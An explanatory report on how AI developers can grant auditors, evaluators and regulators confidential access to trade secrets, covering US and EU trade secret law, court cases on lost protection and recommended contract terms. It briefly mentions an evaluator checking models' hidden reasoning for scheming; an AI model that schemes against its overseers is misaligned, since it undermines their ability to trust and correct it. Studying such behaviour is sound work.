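# Vetted Outside Access to AI Trade Secrets for Standard Setting and Compliance Assessment

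## Trade secrets in AI and the outsiders who ask to see them

A company that builds an AI system (a developer) knows far more about it than it publishes. It holds the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), the training data, the internal test results, and the records of who approved a release and why. Developers keep much of this as trade secrets, which the law protects only as long as they stay secret. Outsiders often need the same material to judge whether a system is safe or whether a company has kept its promises. Vetted outside access is meant to serve both interests. The developer lets an outside person or body examine the material, after checks and under a duty of confidence, and the outsider reports conclusions without making the material public.

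*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, such arrangements were almost always private deals that developers and testing organisations negotiated one by one under confidential contracts. By the end of the year they had become part of US policy. On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

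### What counts as a trade secret

American and European law define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, divides the federal definition into three elements: the information is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets the same three requirements.

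Under trade secret law, information is secret if the people who could profit from it don't already know it and couldn't easily find it out by lawful means. The official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for US states, give the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the public but familiar throughout the foundry trade, and so is not secret. By the same reasoning, a training technique that every large AI laboratory already uses is not secret, even if few people outside those laboratories know about it. Two developers who independently discover the same technique can each hold trade secret rights in it, as long as it has not become generally known in the field.

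The directive also protects collections, since information can be secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components" even when the components are not. A training dataset drawn entirely from public web pages could qualify because the selection and filtering are the developer's own work.

A trade secret's value may be actual or potential, and it may lie in knowing what does not work. The comments to the Uniform Act mention long and expensive research which proves that a process will not work, because a competitor would pay to avoid repeating it. The reasonable measures required to protect a secret can be fairly ordinary, such as telling employees that it exists, restricting it to those who need it, and controlling entry to the premises. Courts expect some care, but not extreme and unduly expensive precautions against espionage. An owner who discloses a secret carelessly can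 lose the protection altogether.

### How much of an AI company this covers

Almost any kind of information can meet these tests. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) lists methods, techniques, processes, procedures, programs and codes, among other things, whether or not they are written down. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) names source code, algorithms, data sets and training materials as the parts of an AI system that companies commonly protect as trade secrets. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives a much broader list, which includes model architecture, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), computing resources, research ideas, business strategy and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability, or is trying to, could be a trade secret if the company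 guards it and a rival would gain from knowing it.

Safety testing also falls within the definition of a trade secret, which matters more for outside assessment than the status of the weights. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient test procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. The developer could have a legitimate reason to withhold the entire procedure, and a reader of its safety documents could not tell whether the test was any good.

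Developers could rely on other forms of protection. A patent gives its owner a monopoly for a limited period in exchange for publishing the invention. If a court later strikes the patent down, the owner loses that protection after having disclosed the invention to competitors. The Uniform Act's drafters gave this as the reason many businesses had turned to secrecy. Copyright protects a program's wording but leaves anyone free to rewrite the underlying method. Secrecy covers the method, as well as things that nobody could patent, such as a failed experiment or a release plan. The University of Utah course notes *Trade secrets and software* point out that it requires no filing with a government agency. However, it gives no protection against a rival who discovers the same thing independently or works it out from a lawfully bought product. According to the preamble of the European Union directive,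 businesses of every size value trade secrets as much as patents.

An owner can claim a trade secret without filing anything, so no office examines the claim first. A court often decides whether the information qualifies only after someone disputes the claim, so owners can claim more than a court would uphold.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that its datasets and how it used them were trade secrets and that the law would destroy those secrets, as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI based part of its case on the Constitution's Takings Clause, which bars the state from taking private property without compensation. To succeed on that part, xAI first had to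 show that the information met the legal definition of a trade secret, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes its claim as too abstract. The district court refused to block the law while the case continued, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, when the Knight Institute argued for greater transparency in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released summaries under the same law, as Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case.

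The constitutional argument would be weaker in the European Union. The United States treats trade secrets as a form of intellectual property, but the EU, as Kilic explains, does not recognise them as an exclusive property right.

### Who asks, and for what

How much an outsider needs to see depends on the question they want to answer. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, contrasts two cases. A researcher checking whether a lending tool discriminates may need only its inputs and outputs, while someone estimating the harm a malicious user could do with an advanced language model may need far more.

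Private auditors ask for more information than other outsiders do. An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and many of those claims concern the organisation as much as the model. An auditor who has only the model cannot tell, for example, whether the company followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information an auditor might use, including technical material such as weights, training records and logs of how the company used its computing power, and ordinary business material such as board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and interviews with staff.

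Evaluators test what a model can do or tends to do, either as part of a wider audit or separately. A few private organisations specialise in this, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. They typically want access to a model before release, and often to a version with its safeguards removed, because they learn little about whether a model can carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. They may also ask for the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

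Public authorities overlap with both groups. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, much as a private evaluator would. A regulator or state attorney general is instead concerned with whether a company has broken the law, and may want the full text of documents that the public has seen only in part.

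Certification bodies certify that a product or a company's management system meets a published standard. For a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, they look mainly at procedures and the records that show people following them. Many academic researchers study public products without special permission, and NTIA warns that they can face claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Standards committees want evidence from several companies about which tests and safeguards work.

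### Judging one company and writing a rule for all

Compliance assessment checks whether one company follows an existing rule. The rule may be a law, a standard or the company's own safety framework, which is a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models and which some developers call a responsible scaling policy. Hattingh reports that most developers of the most advanced systems had voluntarily adopted a framework by 2025. A framework can give an assessor something definite to check, such as a promise to run certain tests before each release, but it can also be too vague to be worth checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as their own claims.

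Secrecy complicates this work but does not make it impossible. A single auditor can read the confidential records and publish only a verdict. If the developer or auditor publishes a fuller document, it can remove the confidential passages from the public version (redaction) and give the complete text to a board or regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor could also read both versions and attest that the redactions were reasonable.

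Standard setting is harder to reconcile with secrecy. A standard is a written set of requirements or test methods for a whole class of companies or systems, and the committee that writes it usually includes engineers from the firms it will affect, since they know the technology best. Suppose such a committee has to decide how hard testers must try to elicit a dangerous ability from a model before they may conclude that the model lacks it. The most useful evidence would be the developers' own records of tests that missed something. But each developer would have to show those records to its competitors, and the information is valuable because competitors don't have it. Once the standard is published, other companies would have to follow it and critics would have to judge it without having seen the records.

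An arrangement that works for an audit may be of little use to a standards committee. People can accept a confidential verdict on one company because they trust the auditor, but a requirement that binds everyone needs reasons that people without access to the trade secrets can examine.

### The terms of access

Developers usually start with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits how the recipient may use the information and with whom it may share it. For more sensitive material, they can add physical and technical controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes stricter controls for more sensitive material: an NDA and restricted handling for documents about procedures, supervised review for operational communications, and a clean room for technical secrets, an isolated environment where people can analyse information but not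 easily remove it. Limits on time and the number of queries can further reduce the risk of disclosure. Apollo Research worked under a query limit when it examined the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for signs of scheming.

An outsider with black-box access to the model itself can send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens the full internals, including the weights. Three papers from 2026 draw the boundaries between these levels in different places: Brundage and colleagues; *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, on testing before release; and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, on investigating incidents afterwards.

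| Source | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Also chain of thought, word probabilities, some internal activity | Also full internal activity, weights and architecture |
| *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* | Inputs and outputs, sometimes chain of thought | Also limited internal signals and the ability to retrain the model on custom data | Full access to internal activity and related signals |
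| *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour | Logs, prompts and records of the system in use, without weights or training data | Weights, training data and the process that produced them |

One scheme can include chain of thought in black-box access, while another includes it only in grey-box access. The second paper classes fine-tuning (retraining on custom data) as grey-box access, but Brundage and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", together with source code and company documents. A contract that promised only "grey-box access" would therefore settle very little, and a sensible one would list the items it covers.

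In practice, companies tend to keep the deeper levels of access to themselves. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes internal teams with full access and external researchers who often work only from inputs and outputs, as companies become more restrictive to keep a competitive edge. The paper on forensics gives an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard example of a black-box investigator.

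The White House commitments do little to change this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five: an internal safety team, an external auditor, a plan for technical controls, minimum internal standards and a review by a board committee. All are voluntary, none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish, and none addresses what an auditor may see. Developers would like to decide that themselves and keep access narrow. Others would give wide access to private auditors bound to confidentiality or to public bodies with legal powers, or would make developers publish more of the material.

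## When showing a secret to an outsider ends its legal protection

A developer can show a trade secret to an outsider without losing legal protection if the outsider has a duty to keep it confidential. Without that duty, the protection can end at once, even if the outsider never repeats the secret. Court cases about shared secrets therefore often depend on whether the paperwork created a duty, what the duty covered and when it ended.

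### The statutory tests

Two American laws and one European law set the main tests. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue under federal law. According to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Sharing Trade Secrets with Other Organizations* (2025), a guide by American trade secret lawyers, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act is the basis of state law everywhere except New York, where courts apply their own case law. Directive 2016/943 gave European Union countries their first common definition of a trade secret after a long period of uneven national protection (Dubey, *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, 2026).

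Under all three laws, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, has value and is protected by reasonable measures. Careless sharing can make it fail both the secrecy and reasonable-measures requirements.

Until 2016, information could be a trade secret under federal law only if "the public" did not generally know it and could not readily find it out. That year, Congress replaced "the public" with a reference to people who could profit from the information, such as competitors.

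The same laws define misappropriation, the wrong for which an owner can sue. It includes stealing a secret, but an auditor who received the secret lawfully also commits it by using or disclosing the secret without consent and in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. The duty usually comes from a written contract, but both American acts also recognise duties that arise from the circumstances in which someone received the information. The European Union directive likewise covers breach of a confidentiality agreement "or any other duty". It also allows a contract to bar the buyer of a product from reverse engineering it to discover the secret, which would otherwise be lawful.

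None of these laws requires absolute secrecy. The comments in the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 1985 Amendments* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1985) explain that an owner can disclose a secret to employees and licensees under controlled conditions and still meet the requirement of "relative secrecy". According to the directive's preamble, someone who acquires a trade secret during an audit under European or national law has acquired it lawfully, but must still respect any duty of confidentiality that the law imposes.

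### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The best-known American statement of this principle comes from a case about pesticides. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit supporting test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted, and it kept the data under strict security because competitors could have used them too.

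Congress changed the rules on the confidentiality of pesticide data twice. The original 1947 law barred the government from disclosing product formulas but did not mention health and safety data. In 1972 Congress allowed applicants to designate parts of their data as trade secrets. The EPA could not publish genuine trade secrets, or use them to assess a competitor's product without the applicant's consent. In 1978 Congress withdrew much of that protection. Applicants received ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. For 15 years after most other data were submitted, the EPA could use them to assess a later application only if the later applicant offered to pay for them. After that, it could use them without restriction. It could also release most health and safety data to the public, though not to foreign or multinational pesticide companies.

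Monsanto sued, arguing, as xAI later would, that the new rules violated the Takings Clause. A district court agreed and barred the EPA from applying them. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, in 1984.

The Court first had to decide whether a trade secret was property. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, held that it was if state law treated it as property. Because a trade secret is intangible, the owner's right extends only as far as the owner's efforts to protect it from disclosure. Blackmun wrote that if an owner reveals the secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information", the property right "is extinguished". Lower courts have applied this statement outside pesticide cases. The federal district court in Manhattan cited it in *Structured Capital Solutions, LLC v. Commerzbank AG* (2016), in which a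 firm accused a bank of using its financing strategy in breach of an agreement.

Monsanto did not lose its rights by giving the data to the EPA. Both sides accepted that much of the material still contained or related to trade secrets. The Court had to decide whether the government would take Monsanto's property if it published the data or used them for a competitor's application. That depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

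| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would later publication or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for designated trade secrets | Yes, unless arbitration gave Monsanto adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Only the limited protection in the new law | No |

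The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep the data confidential. Monsanto had one for the middle period, because the government had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality. It had no such expectation after 1978, because it knew the terms and still submitted data in return for the right to sell its products.

The justices disagreed about data from the earliest period, before 1972. A criminal statute already punished federal employees who disclosed trade secrets without legal authority. The majority held that the statute did not promise confidentiality, because Congress could later authorise disclosure, and that a company in such a closely regulated industry should have expected that it might. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have treated publication of these data as a taking too.

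Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could not stop it. The Court held that the district court had been wrong to block part of the law. The government could take the secrets for a public purpose if it paid for them, and Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation. Hattingh incorrectly describes the Court as striking down that part of the law.

The ruling also covered use without publication. If the EPA had relied on Monsanto's data from the middle period to approve a competitor's pesticide, the competitor would have saved the cost of its own tests without ever reading Monsanto's. The Court treated this as a loss of property too. It considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data, because their value as a trade secret lay in exclusive access. A public body that learned one AI developer's test method and applied it to other developers' models might face a similar claim if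 it had promised not to.

The rule about takings applies only to governments. When a private auditor publishes a secret, the developer's claim is for breach of contract or misappropriation. A company does not always need an explicit promise of confidentiality. Hattingh notes that in 2002 a federal appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists because of a long legal tradition of keeping them secret.

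### How owners lose protection

#### No duty of confidence

The most obvious way for owners to lose protection is to share information without asking for confidentiality. In *Pauwels v. Deloitte*, a man who had shared his spreadsheets with Bank of New York Mellon later claimed them as trade secrets, and the court found his precautions insufficient. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Pauwels v. Deloitte* (2020) reports that the court suggested he could have made a written agreement with the bank, labelled the spreadsheets confidential, limited who could open them and protected them with a password. The court did not treat any of these inexpensive measures as compulsory, but the plaintiff could show very few precautions of any kind.

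A federal court in New York reached a similar result in September 2025 when it dismissed an employer's trade secret claims, as Sullivan & Cromwell described in *Employer's Failure to Require Confidentiality Agreements Leads to Dismissal of Trade Secret Claims* (2025).

A contract that does not require confidentiality does not help protect a secret. The Sedona Conference cites *Nova Chemicals v. Sekisui* (2009), in which a company gave information to its distributor under a licence. A federal appeals court held that the information had lost its protection because the licence did not require the distributor to keep it secret. A developer could make the same mistake by signing an evaluator up to ordinary terms of service that cover acceptable use but not confidentiality.

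#### Material not marked as the contract requires

Many confidentiality agreements protect only information that the owner labels in a particular way. In the late 1990s a small company called Convolve had a method for making computer hard drives faster and quieter. It hoped to license the method to Compaq, which made computers, and Seagate, which made drives. All three signed confidentiality agreements. Under the agreement with Seagate, Convolve had to mark written material as confidential. If it revealed anything orally or in a demonstration, it had to say at the time that the information was confidential and then send a written description within 20 days.

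The companies met in October 1998 and afterwards confirmed in writing that the agreements covered what Convolve had said. Convolve gave two more presentations, in February and April 1999. It sent Seagate the February slides and a letter about the April presentation, but never stated in writing that the contents were confidential. No licence followed, and Convolve sued in 2000.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Convolve's trade secret claims in *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013). For seven of the alleged secrets, it held that Convolve had not sent the notice its contract required, so the information lost any trade secret status on disclosure. Convolve argued that everyone had understood the talks to be confidential, and a Seagate employee testified that he had believed so, but the court said that one person's private belief could not change a contract. The court also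 counted the written confirmation after the first meeting against Convolve, because it suggested that the companies knew written confirmation was necessary.

Convolve then argued that the circumstances gave Seagate an unwritten duty of confidence. The court rejected this too. Once two companies have agreed in writing how to protect certain information, neither can rely on a broader, unwritten duty covering the same information. A badly drafted agreement can thus leave an owner worse off than no agreement, since without one the owner could at least have argued for an unwritten duty.

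The decision has limited value as precedent because the court designated it nonprecedential and applied California contract law to the claims against Seagate. But its reasoning applies closely to AI audits, where auditors interview staff, watch demonstrations and ask follow-up questions on calls. If the contract requires a memo after each of these, someone will eventually forget to write one.

The owner should also identify its secrets before sharing them. The Sedona Conference cites *Walmart v. Cuker Interactive* (2020), in which a company lost a claim because it had not clearly identified its alleged secret before disclosing it to a client. No agreement can turn public knowledge into a trade secret. One of Convolve's ideas had already appeared in a 1993 doctoral dissertation. AI developers publish and read a lot of research, so they could easily find that a supposedly secret test had already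 been published.

#### An agreement that expires

A confidentiality agreement can have two end dates. The first ends the period in which new disclosures are covered, so if an audit overruns it, the agreement doesn't protect whatever the developer shows afterwards. Convolve's agreement with Seagate, for example, covered disclosures until 31 December 2000. The second date ends the auditor's contractual duty to keep confidential what it has already learned.

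By the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a confidentiality duty that expires after two years puts the secret itself at risk. The developer could answer that the auditor has told nobody, that competitors still do not know the information, and that a two-year duty was a reasonable precaution in a fast-changing field. This argument is fair for a release plan that will be public by then anyway, but much weaker for a method the developer still wants to protect, because the developer agreed to the date after which the auditor could disclose it.

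Companies have some reason to accept end dates on confidentiality duties. A Sedona Conference guide warns that some courts distrust duties without a time limit because they can restrain competition. A federal court in Illinois invalidated one such clause in 2016 partly for this reason, although under an Illinois statute a duty is not void merely because it has no time limit. The guide describes a useful compromise, in which the duty lasts for each trade secret as long as that information remains secret.

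#### Subcontractors with no duty

An auditor may ask a biologist to review test questions, or may send files to a company for analysis. If the biologist or company has not promised confidentiality, the auditor has shared the secret with someone who has no contractual duty to protect it.

In *Broker Genius Inc. v. Zalta et al* (2017), Broker Genius asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to stop a rival program called TickPricer while the case continued. The court refused because Broker Genius routinely disclosed its alleged secrets to its licensees and had not shown that it required them to keep the parts visible to users confidential. The licensees' freedom to share those parts was enough for the court to refuse, even if none of them had done so.

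The case does not settle what happens when an auditor, rather than the owner, brings in someone who has no duty of confidentiality. If the contract forbids the auditor to share the material, the developer can argue that it took reasonable precautions and that the auditor breached the contract. The developer is in a weaker position if the contract doesn't mention subcontractors, because the developer may appear to have accepted their involvement.

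#### A leak

A developer can take every sensible precaution and still lose a secret because someone steals or publishes it. The Uniform Act treats unauthorised disclosure as misappropriation because public knowledge can destroy a trade secret.

A leak to one competitor does not necessarily end a trade secret's legal protection. Other competitors may still not know the information, and the owner can ask a court to stop the one who does from using it or passing it on. The owner needs to act quickly, because each additional person who learns the secret weakens the owner's position. Once the information is generally known in the industry, it is no longer a trade secret, even if the leaker acted wrongfully.

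#### A published report that reveals too much

A published audit report can end a trade secret's legal protection without stating the secret. Information loses protection when competitors could readily work it out by lawful means, which include reading a published report. For example, if the report says that a developer detects a dangerous ability by comparing two particular measurements, an expert might be able to rebuild the test from that sentence alone.

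Protection after a disclosure depends partly on how much work competitors would still need to do to learn the secret. The comments to the Uniform Act distinguish a product that anyone can copy quickly from one that takes long and expensive study to understand. A report that reveals the general purpose of a test may leave competitors with months of work to figure out the details, which can remain secret, but protection ends if the report reveals the test's only clever step.

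Publishing a secret ends its protection even if nobody uses the published information. Faegre Drinker describes such a case in *Multimillion Dollar Trade Secret Verdict Reversed by Federal Circuit*. The owners of the alleged secrets had won $18.3 million in damages for misappropriation, but the appeals court found that patents had already disclosed those secrets. The owners objected that nobody had built products from the patents, and the court held that publication was enough.

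### Suing the person who revealed it

A developer that loses a secret through an auditor's breach can usually sue the auditor, but winning does not make the information secret again. A court can award money for the loss and order the auditor to stop using or spreading the information, though such an order is useful only while some secrecy remains.

Under the Uniform Act, an injunction normally ends when the trade secret does, though a court can extend it long enough to remove any head start the wrongdoer gained. In the drafters' example, company A owns a secret, B misappropriates it, and a court forbids B to use it. C then works out the secret lawfully. All three companies in the industry that could profit from the information now have it, so the court should lift the injunction once B's unfair head start is gone. Under the European directive, an injunction should likewise not remain enforceable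 if the information has become public through no fault of the defendant.

Under both American acts, people who receive the secret from the wrongdoer are liable only if they knew or had reason to know that it came from a breach, or that they had received a trade secret by accident or mistake. An engineer at a rival company who reads a leaked method on a public forum might have no idea that it came from a breach. The owner can notify the company, and if the information is still a trade secret, any use after that may be misappropriation. If the company has already built the method into its products, a court applying the Uniform Act can let it continue in return for a reasonable royalty. The directive allows a similar payment in place of an injunction and caps it at what a licence would have cost for the period in which the owner could have prevented the use.

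Public safety can also affect the remedy. The drafters cite a Vietnam War case in which a court refused to stop a company from supplying a misappropriated weapons control system because an injunction would have endangered American troops. A judge might be similarly reluctant to order an AI company to stop running a safety test it had obtained improperly.

An auditor may not be able to pay for the damage a leak causes. A small evaluation organisation could owe far more for a leaked method than it has ever earned, so the developer's right to sue is mostly useful as a deterrent.

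### One safety test and four outsiders

Hattingh's example of a safety test shows how much a secret's legal protection depends on who receives it. A competitor who learned the test's premise could rebuild the test. Suppose nobody else has thought of the test, the developer restricts it to a few employees, and the developer now wants an outsider to confirm that it works.

The first outsider is an auditor whose duty of confidence lasts as long as the test remains secret, so the developer keeps its protection. The auditor can report that the test is sound if the report does not reveal the premise. If the auditor later uses the test while working for a rival, the developer can sue. The Sedona Conference cites *Wellogix v. Accenture*, in which a jury found a company liable for using trade secrets from one business relationship in later work for other clients.

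Now suppose the auditor's duty ends after two years. The result is the same until then. Afterwards, even if the auditor has returned every document, they can explain the premise from memory to another client without breaking the contract, and the developer would probably have no trade secret claim against either of them. The developer may also struggle to enforce the secret against anyone else, because it has shown the test to someone who is free to reveal it.

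When the outsider is a public authority, the result depends on the law under which it receives the test. If that law guarantees confidentiality, the test remains a trade secret and, under *Monsanto*, the developer may be entitled to compensation if an American authority publishes it anyway. If the law allows publication, the test stays secret only until the authority publishes it, and the developer will probably receive no compensation. If the law addresses neither, the developer is in the same weak position as Monsanto before 1972. In Europe, the directive leaves in place both authorities' duties of confidentiality and laws that require disclosure. In either system, the developer should find out which rules apply and label the material before handing it over.

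Finally, the developer presents the test at an open meeting of a standards committee, where engineers from other companies are present and nobody has agreed to keep anything confidential. The test loses its legal protection when the developer explains the premise behind it, even if the committee leaves it out of the standard. Everyone present can use the test, and the developer has nobody to sue because nobody has broken a promise.

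### How large the risk is for a careful audit

An audit under a well-drafted contract carries little legal risk of losing a trade secret. American and European law both expect that owners will share secrets with people who have a duty of confidence. In the cases above, owners mostly lost protection because they had not created such a duty, had not followed their own contract, or were claiming information that was already public. A developer can avoid the first two problems and check for the third.

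These cases came from licensing talks, software sales and other commercial dealings, so they are indirect evidence about AI audits. But they do not suggest that courts would treat an auditor less favourably than a licensee who had made the same promises. A developer that refuses an audit by claiming that any disclosure would destroy its trade secrets is therefore overstating the law.

The larger danger is that a person breaks the agreement or makes a mistake. It also varies with the kind of secret. An auditor can examine model weights on the developer's own computers and leave without a copy, since nobody can memorise billions of numbers. The idea behind a clever test is much harder to contain, because an auditor can remember it. Auditors who work for competing developers pose a particular problem, because they may use one developer's idea in their work for another without remembering where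 they learned it.

The Sedona Conference stresses that no single agreement suits every case. The following terms, which draw on its guidance and on the cases above, would deal with most of the weaknesses:

- The auditor keeps each trade secret confidential for as long as it remains secret. A fixed period can apply to less sensitive information.
- The duty covers everything non-public that the auditor learns during the work, including in conversations and demonstrations, whether or not anyone marks it. The developer can still send written summaries as a record, but its protection does not depend on them.
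- The contract describes the kinds of information it covers without revealing the secrets themselves. The developer keeps a separate, restricted list of what it has shared.
- The definition leaves out information that is already public, that the auditor already knew or that it develops independently. An Arizona court refused to enforce a confidentiality clause in 2013 because its definition extended far beyond information that was truly confidential.
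- Every employee, affiliate and subcontractor accepts the same duty in writing before seeing anything, and the developer receives copies.
- The auditor uses the information only for the audit. People who are developing competing technology do not take part, and the auditor does not use the developer's methods for other clients.
- The auditor follows specified security measures that are at least as strict as those it uses for its own secrets.
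- The developer can check a draft report for trade secrets before publication. This should not give it a general right to change the findings.
- The auditor returns or destroys the material by a stated date and confirms this in writing. If the law requires it to keep some records, it continues to protect them. Epstein Becker Green's summary of the *Commentary on Sharing Trade Secrets with Other Organizations*, which has since appeared in the Sedona Conference's journal, also mentions audits to confirm that the recipient has complied.
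- The auditor reports any suspected leak immediately, and the developer can go straight to court for an emergency order without first completing a lengthy dispute procedure.

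## The companies' case for narrow access

Developers who favour narrow access may accept outside testing, but they object to outsiders deciding what to look at. They would rather choose the assessor, offer the finished model instead of the material behind it, and set the limits of the work in advance.

xAI gave much of the reasoning when it sued California over the state's training-data law. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that consumers care about how a model performs, and that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test models help them far more than details of datasets. Competitors, on the other hand, have the expertise to exploit those details. The lawsuit concerns information posted on a public website, which is a much larger disclosure than showing it to an auditor under contract, so only part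 of the argument carries over to vetted access.

### Why one disclosure can be enough

xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its training data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them, for example by removing duplicates. It gives legal data as an illustration. Many developers would think of using the courts' own websites. A few might also use Justia, a legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office, and their models might be better for it. A rival wouldn't need to steal the dataset to catch up, because the name of the source would be enough.

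The company that finds such a secret pays for the whole search, including the sources that turn out to be useless, while a rival that copies it pays only to collect the good ones. If rivals did this regularly, companies would have less reason to search. xAI made the same argument about training methods in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed with the U.S. Supreme Court in a dispute over drug prices.

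The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson identified a related problem decades ago. Nobody can judge what an idea is worth without seeing it, but someone who has seen it no longer needs to pay for it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models this problem with an inventor and an investor. The inventor can develop an idea alone for part of its value, or reveal some of it to the investor, who can then either pay for it or just use it. If the revealed part is worth *v* and the price is *P*, the investor gains *v* − *P* by paying and *v* by taking, so the investor does better by taking it at any price above zero.

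Suppose an idea is worth $80 million with the investor's help and $40 million without it. Both the inventor and the investor would gain from a deal at $60 million. But once the inventor has explained the idea, the investor can use it without paying and keep the full $80 million. The inventor foresees this, reveals nothing and settles for $40 million, so the other $40 million is never created. Stephenson and colleagues also cite research by Dushnitsky and Shaver on 1,600 start-ups, which found that many funding relationships never formed, possibly because founders feared imitation.

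A confidentiality agreement should make taking the idea less attractive, but Stephenson and colleagues consider it a weak remedy because the owner has to discover the misuse, prove it and pay for a lawsuit. They propose sealed hardware as a replacement, so they have some reason to stress the faults of contracts.

The model only partly fits an audit. An auditor is not deciding whether to buy the idea and usually has no product that could use it. An auditor caught leaking could also lose its other clients, whereas the investor in the model deals with the inventor only once. But the investor offers money in return for the risk. Much of the benefit of an audit goes to the public, while the developer bears most of the loss from a leak. A developer deciding alone will therefore tend to allow less access than would be best for everyone.

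### What an outsider could carry away

A rival can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In a technique called distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The model's chain of thought and word probabilities are especially useful for this because they reveal more than the answer alone. Evaluators may ask for both, sometimes before release and with the safeguards removed, so a stolen evaluator account could help a rival more than an ordinary customer's account.

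Developers try to forbid copying in their terms of use. ChatGPT's terms, for example, prohibit many methods of reverse engineering, according to legal scholarship cited in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026). But once a model is on sale, a rival can query it as a customer. Evaluators add risk through their access to unreleased models, deeper outputs and a high volume of queries. A query limit like the one Apollo Research worked under reduces the risk from query volume.

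Access to a model can also reveal some of its training data. Models memorise parts of their training text, and someone who queries a model repeatedly can sometimes recover passages word for word. xAI describes models as able to "memorize and then extrapolate" from their datasets. An evaluator who recovered a passage from a private collection would learn that the developer had used that collection, which is the kind of fact xAI wants to protect.

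Companies can also object that auditors will remember what they see. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a guide for AI companies, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk recommend that employees see only the data, code and systems their role requires, because a leak could give a competitor what might otherwise take years and billions of dollars to replicate. xAI says that it limits access by role and by time, and that only staff who need its datasets know where it stores them. But an auditor checking whether a company followed its own release procedure may have to trace one decision from the test results to the board, and could end up with a wider view than most of the engineers. The same auditor might examine a rival next month or go to work for one. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that fierce competition for AI engineers is leading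 companies to sue competitors and former employees over trade secrets.

Those lawsuits can be hard to win. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain its secrets, but a federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from those engineers, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed, arguing that the judge improperly discounted supporting allegations. OpenAI may have done nothing wrong, or it may be that the owner of a secret can rarely see enough of a rival's work to show where an idea came from. The dismissal came too early to tell which, but a developer whose former auditor joined a competitor would face the same difficulty.

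A small evaluator may also be easier to break into than the developer. xAI says it runs security alerts and simulated breaches, which an organisation with a few dozen staff may struggle to match. If that organisation holds material from four developers, a thief can get all of it in one break-in. Having evaluators work on the developer's own machines would reduce this risk without limiting what they can see.

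### Candid records and voluntary sharing

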